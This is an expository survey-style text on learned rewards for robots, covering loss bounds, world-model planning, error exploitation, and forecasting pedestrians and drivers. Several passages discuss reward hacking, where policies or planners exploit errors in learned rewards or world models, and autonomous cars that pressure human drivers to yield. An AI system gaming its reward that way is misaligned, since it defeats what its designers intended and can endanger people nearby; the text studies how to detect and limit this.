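When the true reward is unknown, a robot can still estimate how badly its policy might do under the rewards that fit the evidence. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed. If its possible loss is too high, it should ask for more demonstrations before touching a patient. Their method has four steps:

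1. Use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to sample many rewards that fit the demonstrations.
2. For each reward, subtract the policy's return from the best possible return.
3. Sort these losses from smallest to largest.
4. Read off the loss at a chosen percentile, moving up a few places to allow for sampling error.

For example, with 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest loss, not the 950th, bounds the 95th percentile with 95 per cent confidence. The method compares the policy with the best one for the demonstrator's reward, so the demonstrator does not have to be perfect.

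In the coffee example at β = 1, two demonstrated detours leave a 21 per cent chance that the owner is indifferent, so the 95th-percentile loss for a robot that always takes the detour is 0.6. After five demonstrated detours, that chance drops below 5 per cent, so the 95th-percentile loss falls to 0. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same kind of bound to choose which demonstrations to request.

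Brown and Niekum's method has to solve a planning problem for every sampled reward, which is impractical for a task learned from images. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using ranked demonstrations. Its method, Bayesian REX, trains a neural network to extract features and then changes only the weights in the last layer. It can sample 100,000 rewards in five minutes on a laptop.

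Bayesian REX samples many possible reward functions and uses them to compute a lower bound on a policy's return, which can help detect reward hacking. A policy may score well on average by exploiting an error that many of the sampled rewards share, yet score badly under the rest. A low bound can reveal this even when the average is high.

These bounds cover only the rewards the method can represent, so if a feature is missing, the bound may be low even when the owner would strongly object to what the robot does. A wrong value of β can also make the bound misleading.

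### Training a trial policy

The most demanding check is to train a policy on the learned reward, preferably in simulation, and watch what it does. This can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But if the policy fails, the training may be at fault rather than the reward.

A good trial result can also be misleading. With a learned penalty of 1, the coffee robot takes the ordinary detour, as a careful owner wants. But if that detour is blocked and only a longer one remains, the robot will go over the laptop, because it ranks the direct path above the long detour. The trial should therefore include changed layouts.

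Engineers should also train the trial policy from scratch. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did very badly. The rewards were reasonable only for the behaviour the original policies had settled into.

### Matching the checks to the use

A reward has to be more accurate when the robot searches harder for high scores. Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 is bad but scores higher than any good one. There is a 1 per cent chance that 100 recorded attempts include such a trajectory. A planner that simulates 10,000 random trajectories has a 63 per cent chance of finding one, and a policy that practises a million times will almost certainly find one. Reinforcement learning then makes the bad behaviour more common. In a test called CriticHack, training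 against a fixed learned reward could increase both successes and wrong-object failures.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* concludes that the best judges are ready to select and filter attempts, but that none is yet good enough to monitor a robot or guide a policy's training step by step.

| Use | What the reward must get right | Checks to require |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | The order of finished attempts | Held-out rankings that include real failures, and a person's review of a sample of the attempts kept |
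| Monitoring | Setbacks as they happen, and whether the camera can see them | Precision and recall for each type of setback, and tests with the decisive view hidden |
| Planning | The order of all the trajectories the planner might consider | A review of the highest-scoring forecasts in many layouts, and a bound on the loss where the features are known |
| Training a policy | Scores for behaviour that nobody has recorded | All the checks above, reward distances on simulated tasks with known rewards, and a trial policy trained from scratch and tested in changed layouts |

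## Planning ahead with a learned reward and a learned model of the world

A planner needs a world model to predict movements across the table and a reward model to score them.

### Training the world model

The training data are records of a state, the action the robot took and the state that followed. Nobody has to judge whether the action was good, so clumsy and failed attempts are useful too. A network predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and training shrinks the error:

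> loss = average of (predicted next state − actual next state)²

A planner chains many predictions together, so it helps to train the network on chained predictions too. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from the LEAF Lab, trains its network to predict several steps in a row from its own earlier predictions and penalises the error at each step.

Camera images contain too many numbers to predict one by one. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) built a world model of a driving game from two networks. The first compresses each image from 21,168 numbers to 32 and can rebuild a rough image from them. The second combines those 32 numbers with an action and a running summary of earlier steps, and outputs a probability distribution over the next 32. Training used 600 recorded episodes and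 took about ten hours on one graphics processor. The recordings included deliberate mistakes, because a network trained without examples of a car leaving the road has no basis for predicting what happens off the road.

### The planning loop

*Model predictive control* uses the two models as follows:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Generate many candidate action sequences of a fixed length, called the horizon.
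3. Use the world model to predict the trajectory that each sequence would produce.
4. Add up the reward model's scores along each predicted trajectory.
5. Execute the first action, or the first few, of the best sequence.
6. Observe the new state and plan again.

Planners differ mainly in step 2. Kazantzidis and colleagues sample sequences at random. Nabail and colleagues start with a bell-shaped distribution over sequences and adjust it to raise the expected score. If both models are neural networks, a planner can also calculate how a small change to each action would change the score, and use this to improve a sequence gradually.

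Replanning limits the damage from a bad forecast. If the wrist turns further than predicted, the next plan starts from the wrist's actual position, but it cannot undo a spill that has already happened.

### Combining a belief about the owner with a forecast

Suppose the owner in the coffee example is packing up to leave. Let p be the probability that the owner is careful, and q the forecast probability that the laptop will still be there when the arm arrives. The direct path always loses 1 point for its length. It loses 2 more only if the owner is careful and the laptop is still there. If p and q are independent:

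> expected return of the direct path = −1 − 2 × p × q

The detour returns −1.6 whatever happens, so the direct path wins when p × q is below 0.3.

| p | q | p × q | Expected return, direct path | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 | −2.32 | Detour |
| 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −1.66 | Detour |
| 0.66 | 0.4 | 0.26 | −1.53 | Direct path |
| 0.79 | 0.4 | 0.32 | −1.63 | Detour |

The robot's belief is 0.66 after one demonstrated detour and 0.79 after two. A second demonstration can therefore change the plan even though the forecast stays the same.

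Independence is doubtful here, because a careful owner who sees the arm coming may move the laptop. Suppose careful owners leave it there 35 per cent of the time and indifferent owners 79 per cent. With p at 0.66, q is still 0.5 overall, but the probability that the owner is careful and the laptop is there falls from 0.33 to 0.23, which makes the direct path best on average. To account for this, the robot must forecast what each kind of owner would do. Some owners may also object to a plan that is best on average but has a 23 per cent chance of carrying coffee over a laptop they care about, so more cautious rules are worth considering.

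### How far ahead to look

An arm moving at 0.2 metres per second covers 0.4 metres in two seconds. A planner with a two-second horizon gives the direct path and the detour the same score of −0.4, because neither has reached the laptop yet. A longer horizon would reveal the difference, but it costs more computing and relies on less accurate predictions. Many planners therefore add a value function:

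> score = predicted reward up to the horizon + value of the last predicted state

For a careful owner, the best move after 0.4 metres of the direct path is to go back and take the detour, so the value there is −2.0. After 0.4 metres of the detour, the value is −1.2. The totals are −2.4 for the direct path and −1.6 for the detour, so the planner picks the detour without predicting as far as the laptop.

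Nabail and colleagues train their value function on recorded steps, adjusting the value of each state towards the learned reward for the step plus the discounted value of the next state. Planning can then account for rewards far in the future without a long chain of predictions, but every error in the learned reward passes into the value function. On three simulated tasks, lengthening the horizon from 7 steps to 11 improved their results. They note that longer horizons might help further but would require much more computation.

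Prediction errors grow along the chain because each prediction is the input to the next. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives how accurate a model must be for a given horizon. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong outcomes of any action. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and measure the horizon as 1 ÷ (1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which discounted rewards still matter. There can be no two policies that the model ranks one way by more than ε, and the real world the other way by more than ε, as long as:

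> horizon < √(ε ÷ δ)

With ε = 1 and δ = 1 per cent, the limit is 10 steps. Reaching 100 steps requires δ = 0.01 per cent, so planning ten times as far requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate. The proof covers only worlds with finitely many states, so the rule is a rough guide for a robot arm.

### How a planner exploits errors

A planner looks for the plan with the highest score, and some plans score highly only because of model errors. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and errors in the two models shift each plan's score at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring plan will be overrated by about 1.25 on average. With 10,000 plans, the average overestimate rises to about 1.9.

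In the coffee example, suppose the world model was trained on few fast movements and wrongly predicts that the arm can cross the laptop in a quarter of a second. For a careful owner, the direct path then has a predicted return of −1.5, slightly better than the detour's. The crossing actually takes a second and the return is −3, so the robot picks the worse path even though the reward model was exactly right.

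*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if one policy has a higher predicted return than another but a lower real return. Any set of policies that includes all the small variations on some policy contains such a reversed pair, unless predicted and real returns rank the policies identically or one of the two returns is the same for every policy. If some small change to a policy raises the predicted return but lowers the real one, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no small change does this, one of the two exceptions must hold. Restricting the robot to nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out a reversed pair, because that set still contains small variations. However, the theorem doesn't show that the reversal is large or that a planner will find it.

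The paper also proves that for every reversal caused by a wrong world model, some wrong reward would cause the same reversal in the real world. An engineer who sees only the robot's bad choice therefore can't tell which model to fix. Comparing the predicted trajectory with the actual one should help. If the arm moved as predicted and the owner still objected, the reward model is more likely to be wrong.

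Errors in the two models can also combine. Suppose the true values of p and q are both 0.6, so their product is 0.36 and the detour is best. If the robot underestimates one of them by 10%, the product is 0.32 and it still takes the detour. If it underestimates both by 10%, the product is 0.29 and it goes over the laptop. Combined errors can be worse with neural networks, because the world model may predict a situation that could never occur. The reward model has had no training on such situations, so its score there may be badly wrong too.

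### Repairing the world model with comparisons

Recording more data where the world model is wrong can help correct it, but may be dangerous or expensive. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) instead asks people which of two imagined trajectories is more physically realistic. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with the return replaced by the logarithm of the probability that the world model assigns to each trajectory. Training on the answers makes realistic trajectories more probable under the model.

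The wording of the question people are asked when they compare attempts can affect what the reward model learns. Suppose the world model wrongly lets an agent pass through the wall of a maze and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. If people are asked which attempt was better at the task, they may choose the shorter one, and the reward model would then reinforce the error, whereas they would reject the shorter attempt if asked which was more realistic.

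RENEW trains several world models and starts more of the imagined trajectories in states where the models' predictions differ. The table shows the percentage of moves predicted correctly in simulated mazes after 1,600 comparisons.

| Maze | Before repair | Starting states chosen evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

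In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons with evenly chosen starting states made the pretrained model worse, while RENEW improved it.

Comparisons are a very inefficient way to learn physics from scratch. In these small worlds, it took about a million of them to match or beat 1,000 recorded moves. A robot that can safely collect more recordings should do that before turning to comparisons. The labels came from a program that knew the true physics. The tests measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, but not whether it improved planning.

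### Asking people about imagined behaviour

The method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, called ReQueST, trains the reward model on people's judgements of four kinds of imagined trajectory:

- ones on which several reward models disagree most;
- ones with the highest predicted reward, to catch reward hacking;
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to check what the model treats as unsafe;
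- ones unlike any that the person has labelled.

The person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward models train on the answers, and the cycle repeats.

ReQueST can also generate less realistic trajectories to get more information from the user's answers. In a simple navigation task, where the agent trained in one corner and was tested in another, next to a trap, the method worked best when it could generate positions that the agent could not have reached. In a racing game, it worked best when the trajectories strictly followed the world model. Simulated users gave all the answers.

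Generating these trajectories is slow. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on a racing game with a real person answering its queries, each 50-step trajectory took over three minutes to compute, and the best result needed 75 of them, or 242 minutes. In their own method, DROPJ, the person instead drives inside the world model, including off the road on purpose, and five minutes of this produced enough material. With the same kind of labels, DROPJ's policy also scored somewhat higher than ReQueST's, though the evidence for that is weak (p = 0.06).

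The person then compares pairs of short clips and says whether either is unsafe. If exactly one is unsafe, the reward model is trained towards a 100 per cent preference for the safe clip. If both are safe, it is trained towards only a 75 per cent preference for the better one. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75 per cent preference corresponds to a difference in return of 1.1, while a target of 100 per cent pushes the difference up without limit. Safety can therefore outweigh speed in the learned reward.

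The person answered 500 questions in about 66 minutes. The car left the road significantly less often than with ordinary comparisons. It also slowed down for bends, and it scored significantly lower than with ordinary comparisons that allowed ties. When trained on a second person's answers, the car never left the road in its test drives. The two people disagreed on about 2 per cent of the questions involving an unsafe clip and 23 per cent of the others.

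Several further tests explored what could go wrong:

- With a world model trained on 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, the car still drove fairly well. With 10, it could barely drive.
- Corrupting 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips did limited damage, but the method broke down once more than 15 per cent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.
- Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm. Changing both caused a large drop, probably because the reward model had learned to tell them apart by colour.

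A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, with a separate weight for each hazard. Lowering the weight on hitting cars also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. An engineer therefore can't always change the weight on one hazard without affecting how often the car hits another. The study took place entirely in a driving game, where wrong predictions cause no physical damage.

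### Exploring where the models are uncertain

While a robot is still learning, its most useful trips may be those whose outcome it can't predict. UBP2, the method of Nabail and colleagues, trains several copies of the reward model, the world model and the value function, and measures how much the copies disagree. The planner then maximises:

> sum over the horizon of γᵗ × (reward + λᵣ × reward uncertainty + λ_d × world-model uncertainty) + γᴴ × (value + λ_q × value uncertainty)

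Here t counts steps, H is the horizon, and each λ sets how strongly the planner favors one kind of uncertainty. The program adjusts all three λs during training. It also selects clips with high predicted rewards and high reward uncertainty for comparison. Once the program has used its allotted comparisons, the robot switches from planning to a learned policy.

Nabail and colleagues tested this on ten simulated manipulation tasks, computing the answers from the true reward. The table gives success rates averaged over all of training, so learning faster raises a method's score.

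| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without world-model uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Without the new way of choosing comparisons | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

Two methods that learned from comparisons without a world model scored 61.6 and 60.8 per cent. Planning by itself therefore added very little, and most of the gain came from deciding where to explore and which comparisons to ask for. Reward uncertainty contributed least, perhaps because it is already used to choose comparisons.

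The paper also bounds the method's *regret*, here the total return lost over N episodes compared with always following the best policy. Leaving out constants, the bound is:

> regret ≤ H³ × √N × (Γ_d^1.5 + Γ_r^1.5) + total error in the value function

The Γ terms measure how much the episodes could reveal about the world and the reward. If these terms and the value errors grow slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the planner always finds the best plan and that the models' uncertainty estimates are accurate. It also uses a different kind of model from the neural networks in the experiments.

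Seeking out uncertainty is reasonable in a simulator but risky when a robot is carrying coffee near a laptop. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to be careful or indifferent. The direct path, which passes over the laptop, has an expected return of −2 with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot adds the standard deviation as a bonus, the path scores −1, and the robot takes it to find out which kind of owner it has. If the robot subtracts the standard deviation instead, the path scores −3, and the robot takes the detour.

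### Planning with a forecast of an expert

A planner can also draw on a forecast of what a good driver would do. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, trained a network on 25 hours of simulated driving to give a probability to any four-second trajectory. The planner then picks the trajectory with the highest total of two terms:

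> score = log P(an expert would drive this way) + log P(goal, given this trajectory)

The first term covers everything nobody wrote down, such as staying in lane. The second can change from trip to trip and may include new costs. Strange plans score badly because experts seldom drive that way, which should also make errors harder to exploit.

The coffee example shows why this can stand in for a reward. At β = 1, a careful owner takes the direct path, the ordinary detour and the long detour with probabilities of 14.5, 59.0 and 26.5 per cent. The logarithms of these probabilities are −1.93, −0.53 and −1.33, and the differences between them equal the differences between the three returns. If a phone lies under the ordinary detour and the owner adds a penalty of 1 for passing over it, the scores become −1.93, −1.53 and −1.33. The long detour now scores highest, so the robot takes it, although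 the owner would have demonstrated it only about a quarter of the time.

In a town the network had not been trained on, with other traffic, one version of the imitative planner completed every test drive without a collision. The best earlier imitation method did so on 66 per cent of drives, and a planner with an ordinary world model and a hand-written reward for avoiding obstacles did so on 48 per cent. The planner with the hand-written reward also spent 21 per cent of its time in the wrong lane, compared with 0.1 per cent for the imitative planner.

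Rhinehart and colleagues then gave the planner two kinds of instruction it had not been trained on. When all its waypoints were on the wrong side of the road, it still completed every drive in the training town and 70 per cent in the new one, almost always in the correct lane. When they added a cost for potholes, it hit 10 of 230 potholes in the training town, compared with 177 without the cost. In the new town it hit 35 of 154, compared with 82, but completed drives fell from 100 to 70 per cent. These figures come from only ten drives per town.

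### Training a policy inside a world model

Predicting video for hundreds of candidate plans at every step is too slow for most robots. The alternative is to do the imagining beforehand and use it to train a policy, often a vision-language-action model that has so far only copied demonstrations. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, do this in five steps:

1. Train a video model on a large set of robot recordings, so that it predicts the next frames from recent frames and the robot's actions.
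2. Fine-tune it on the policy's own attempts. Most recordings show successes, and without this step the model predicts failures badly.
3. From one real starting image, have the policy make a group of imagined attempts.
4. Use a separate network to judge whether each attempt succeeded.
5. Make the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed ones less likely, then repeat.

Each attempt's score is its result minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight attempts succeed, each success scores +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The program discards any group in which every attempt has the same result, because it provides no information.

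Attempts last hundreds of frames, and errors in early frames would normally spoil the later ones. Zhu, Yan and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the input frames during training, so the model learns to continue from imperfect images. The trained policies beat policies trained directly on real attempts. They also corrected their own mistakes in ways that did not appear in the demonstrations.

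Simulating whole attempts makes success easy to define but requires long predictions. *RISE* (2026) instead uses a world model that predicts the result of one short burst of actions and estimates how much better or worse than usual that burst was, without predicting how the task ends. This shortens the chain of predictions but makes the method rely more on its estimate of progress. RISE outperformed the methods it was compared with in every scenario.

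*World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to judge attempts imagined by a world model and stop them once the task appeared complete. The starting policy was trained on five demonstrations per task in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Practice in the world model raised average success from 74.9 to 79.6 per cent. Most of the gain came from one of the four groups of tasks, where success rose from 74.2 to 86.6 per cent. On the longest tasks, it rose only from 57.0 to 57.8 per cent.

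A rival method that trained its policy in the LIBERO simulator itself averaged 79.2 per cent, so the learned world model worked about as well for training as the simulator it imitated. But demonstrations alone were not enough to train the world model, so Xiao and colleagues also ran the policy in the simulator, with random variation in its actions, to record what happened when it strayed from the demonstrations. Without a simulator, a real robot arm would have to make those attempts.

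## Forecasting people by inferring what they want

A robot can predict what a person will do by inferring a reward function from how people have behaved before. It plans from where the person is now to find the actions that would earn that reward, and treats those actions as likely. The inference is the same as in learning from demonstrations, but here the robot uses the result to keep out of the person's way.

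### Pedestrians and what they avoid

*Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff et al., 2009) used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to forecast where pedestrians will walk. The method learns a cost for each feature of the surroundings rather than for each place, so the forecast adapts when someone moves the furniture and can work in a building where the robot has never watched anyone. The robot can then plan paths that balance its travel time against disruption to pedestrians.

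Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, tested the idea on 92 videos of two outdoor scenes, in which people walked to or from a parked car or passed through. Software labelled the ground and objects as grass, footpath, building, car and so on. The reward was a weighted sum of 40 features, mostly the probability of each label at a spot and the distance to the nearest area with that label. The researchers trained on 80 per cent of the data. They tested each forecaster on the rest by giving it the start and the destination and measuring the probability it assigned to the steps the person actually took.

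| Forecaster | Log-loss per step | Typical probability of the actual step |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward, planning all the way to the destination | 1.594 | 20% |
| Scene features, looking one step ahead | 1.935 | 14% |
| Counts of earlier moves at each spot | 2.152 | 12% |
| Random walk | 2.197 | 11% |

Twenty per cent is nearly twice the accuracy of a random guess, which is right one time in nine. Higher accuracy is difficult because a person crossing open ground has many nearly equal routes. Predicting from counts of earlier moves barely beat guessing because too few people had crossed any given spot. The inferred reward also captured a preference for the footpath. Many people in the training videos kept to it, so the forecast did too, even where cutting across the car park was shorter.

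The learned weights carried over between the scenes. Weights from the first scene forecast paths in the second with an average error of 7.5 pixels, compared with 9.0 for weights learned in the second scene. Weights from the second scene forecast paths in the first with an average error of 10.4 pixels, compared with 9.9 for weights learned there. Kitani and colleagues think the first scene's weights transferred so well because it had more recordings (56 videos against 36).

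### Working out where someone is going

A robot in a real building seldom knows in advance where a person is going. In a further test, Kitani and colleagues had their program infer the destination. For most activities, the forecasting error came close to its minimum after about 30 per cent of the walk.

The inference is Bayes' rule again. A goal is plausible if the path so far would make a sensible start to a trip there. If people simply prefer short routes, the robot can score each goal by the extra distance it would imply:

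> extra distance = distance walked + shortest distance still to go − shortest distance from the start
>
> P(goal) ∝ prior probability × exp(−β × extra distance)

Suppose a walker starts 6 metres from both a desk and a door, and the robot initially considers both goals equally likely. After walking 3 metres, the walker is 3 metres from the desk and 7 metres from the door.

| Goal | Walked | Still to go | From the start | Extra distance | P at β = 1 | P at β = 0.25 |
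|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 3 m | 3 m | 6 m | 0 m | 98% | 73% |
| Door | 3 m | 7 m | 6 m | 4 m | 2% | 27% |

The walker has gone no extra distance if they are heading to the desk, but if they are heading to the door, they have taken a 10-metre route where 6 metres would have been enough. That detour is unlikely at β = 1, but at β = 0.25 people wander enough to make it quite possible.

The prior can account for a person's habits. If this person heads for the door nine times in ten, the probability of the desk drops to 86 per cent at β = 1 and to 23 per cent at β = 0.25, so the goal the robot expects now depends on β.

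The formula divides all the probability among the goals on the robot's list. If the walker is going to a window beyond the desk, and the window isn't on the list, the robot will still assign the desk a probability of 98 per cent.

### DARKO: learning the goals as well

Rhinehart and Kitani (2016), in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that finds the goals for itself. DARKO starts with no map, no goals and no reward, and learns them from a camera on a person's hat:

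1. Software tracks the wearer's position and recognises the objects they pick up or put down.
2. DARKO describes each state by the position, the objects in the wearer's hands and the kind of room where they last stopped. It adds every new state, and every move between states, to its map.
3. When the wearer stops, DARKO adds that state to its list of goals and closes the episode.
4. It updates the reward weights with one step of the maximum entropy method.
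5. During the next episode, it scores every known goal with the formula above, using its value function in place of distance.

The objects matter because someone who has just picked up a mug is more likely to be going to the kitchen. With hand-labelled actions and goals, DARKO gave the true goal an average probability of 76 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when its reward could depend only on position.

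The recordings came from two homes, two offices and a laboratory. They covered more than 15 days of activity and about 200 trips, and the wearers followed scripts they had helped to write. The table gives the mean probability that each method assigned to the true goal, averaged here over the five places.

| Method | With automatic detection | With hand-labelled goals and actions |
|---|---|---|
| DARKO | 49% | 76% |
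| Logistic regression on the current state | 40% | 62% |
| Max-margin classifier on recent states | 40% | 62% |
| Recurrent neural network | 35% | 47% |
| Equal probability for every goal | 15% | 15% |

All the rival methods used DARKO's tracking and goal detection, so the differences in results come from the forecasting. The neural network was probably hurt most by the shortage of data, with only about 40 trips per place. Perfect detection improved DARKO by 27 percentage points, about three times its lead over the best rival when both used automatic detection, so in 2016 better computer vision would have helped more than a better theory of what people want.

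DARKO also predicted how long each trip would last. In the offices and the laboratory, its median error was 6 to 18 per cent, while a method that looked up the most similar earlier trip was off by 35 to 43 per cent. In the two homes, DARKO did very slightly worse than the lookup.

Rhinehart and Kitani also proved a limit on how much DARKO loses by learning as it goes. After t episodes with d features, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed reward chosen in hindsight by at most 2B√(2td), where B caps the size of the weights. Quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles this limit, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. However, DARKO cannot predict that a place is a goal the first time someone goes there, because it learns this only when they stop.

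### Becoming less sure when the person does something unexpected

No list of goals is complete, and a robot can also miss a person's reason for walking in a curve, such as a puddle. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot continuously estimate β from the person's movements. Like Bobu and colleagues, they treat a low β as a sign that the robot's model fits the person's behavior badly.

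Suppose the walker is now 3 metres from the desk, and the robot is sure they are going there. To keep the arithmetic short, assume they can step 1 metre in one of four directions and β is either 10 or 0.05.

| Next step | Extra distance | Probability at β = 10 | Probability at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the desk | 0 m | 99.998% | 26% |
| Left | 1.16 m | 0.001% | 25% |
| Right | 1.16 m | 0.001% | 25% |
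| Back | 2 m | almost 0% | 24% |

The planner rejects any position where the chance of a collision is above 1 per cent. At β = 10, the robot only has to avoid the spot between the walker and the desk, but at β = 0.05 it has to avoid all four spots.

Now the walker steps left to avoid spilled coffee that the robot hasn't detected. That step is about 28,000 times as probable under the low β as under the high one, so the robot's confidence drops immediately and the region it avoids widens. A step towards the desk favours the high β by less than 4 to 1, so confidence would take about eight ordinary steps to recover. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues move the probabilities back towards equality, which gives old evidence less weight and speeds up the recovery. Their robot tracks about ten values of β.

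They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods did about equally well.
- When people walked round a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. Both fixed robots came closer to the person, and both took longer to arrive.
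- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot arrived several seconds sooner.

So permanent caution was no substitute for noticing when the model had stopped working. The guarantee is weaker than the 1 per cent threshold suggests, though, because the planner takes the risk at the most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole trip. Ten independent moments with a 1 per cent risk each would add up to nearly 10 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. (The next section covers safety filters, which restrict what a robot may do whatever its planner prefers.)

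### People respond to the robot

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person ignores the robot. This suits a small drone that tries not to disturb anyone, and it is always true when the person's motion is replayed from a recording. But people do react to a nearby car or large robot arm, so a forecast of their behavior depends on the robot's plan.

Suppose a person and a robot reach a doorway that only one of them can use at a time. The person loses 2 points by waiting and 20 in a collision. At β = 1, if the robot waits, the person walks straight through with a probability of 88 per cent. A robot that assumes this probability stays the same whatever it does will always wait. But if the robot goes first, a person who sees it coming must choose between losing 2 points and losing 20, and will almost certainly let it pass. The robot therefore needs a separate forecast of what the person will do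 for each of its own plans.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, turned this into a method for driving:

1. Learn a driver's reward function beforehand, using inverse reinforcement learning.
2. For each plan the car might follow, work out the driver's best response to it.
3. Choose the plan that gives the car the highest return once the driver has responded.

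Step 2 assumes that the driver can tell what the car is about to do, which is reasonable only over a short horizon. The car found several unprogrammed ways to influence drivers. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. A user study suggested that real drivers respond in the intended direction.

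This kind of planning can make a robot pushy, because a planner that predicts people will give way will take advantage of it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) raises this problem and adds a courtesy term to the car's objective. The paper also found that courtesy helps explain how people drive in recordings of real traffic. In the doorway example, suppose the robot loses 1 point by waiting. A selfish robot goes first to avoid that loss, but a robot that counts the person's 2-point loss as its own will wait.

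It is also dangerous to expect a response from someone who isn't looking. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the person in the doorway is reading their phone, and would therefore walk on as if the robot were not there, the chance of a collision is nearly 9 per cent. A robot can test whether someone is paying attention before it commits to a movement. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had a car choose movements that reveal another driver's style or attention, such as inching forward at an intersection to see what the driver does. This worked significantly better than passive observation.

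### When inferring a reward beats learning behaviour directly

A robot could also predict people's movements without inferring a reward, by training a neural network on recordings. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares this approach with reward inference in simulated traffic. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes. There are trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes, and a human driver is behind the robot car in the middle or left lane. The robot car's best plan is to merge left in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. To find that plan, the car has to predict how the driver will respond to a move it has not yet made.

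Both predictors first learned from recordings of the driver alone on the road. The reward-based predictor assumed that the driver values progress, staying in lane and avoiding collisions, and learned how much weight the driver gives each. Before it had any data on the two cars together, it predicted that the driver would brake, because braking avoids a collision. The neural network's data contained no examples of the driver reacting to anything, so it predicted no reaction, and the car let the driver pass.

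More data did not necessarily help the network. The driver reacted only mildly in recordings made near a car moving at constant speed. When the robot car collected its own data, it never tried the merge and so never learned that it would work. The network caught up only when Swamy and colleagues gave it examples of the best possible merges, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the reward-based predictor. Reinforcement learning with no model of the driver used several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

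The reward-based predictor had an unfair advantage here, since the simulated driver followed exactly the model it assumed. Swamy and colleagues therefore created eight other drivers who broke its assumptions. Some had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or panicked when a car came close. One tried to stay in front of the robot. Reward-based prediction still did better at first with nearly all of them. Given enough data, the network matched it with most of the drivers but did not surpass it.

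Part of this was luck. The car merged because its predictor wrongly forecast that the aggressive driver would slow down. Its planner looked only a short way ahead, so with an accurate forecast it would have passed up the merge, whose benefits came later. In a different task, the two errors could just as easily have made each other worse instead of cancelling out.

Swamy and colleagues expect direct learning to perform better in general when it has plenty of data from the right situations, although their experiments did not show this. They also describe a task in which the robot is behind a driver and is trying to get them to move over. The forecast hardly matters there, because most wrong predictions still lead to the right plan. All the drivers in the study were simulated, so it is better evidence of why each approach fails than of how often it would fail on a real road.

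| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few recordings, and people's main concerns are known | Inferred reward | It has only a few weights to learn |
| The robot will do something that no recording shows | Inferred reward | It can work out a response to a new situation |
| Many recordings of people reacting to similar robots | Direct learning | It can pick up habits that no simple reward explains |
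| People's goals or concerns are missing from the model | Direct learning, or an inferred reward with an adaptive β | A fixed reward will be confidently wrong |

### What leading forecasters use

Direct learning dominates self-driving research, where recordings are plentiful. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset alone contains over 570 hours of driving, according to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). A forecaster is given 1 second of movement and predicts the next 8. *Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that most current forecasters imitate the recorded data, either by outputting trajectories directly or by first choosing among possible end points. Many use Transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to combine the movements of road users with a detailed map. MTR v3, from one such family of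 models, won Waymo's 2024 motion prediction challenge, according to *Beyond Features* (2025).

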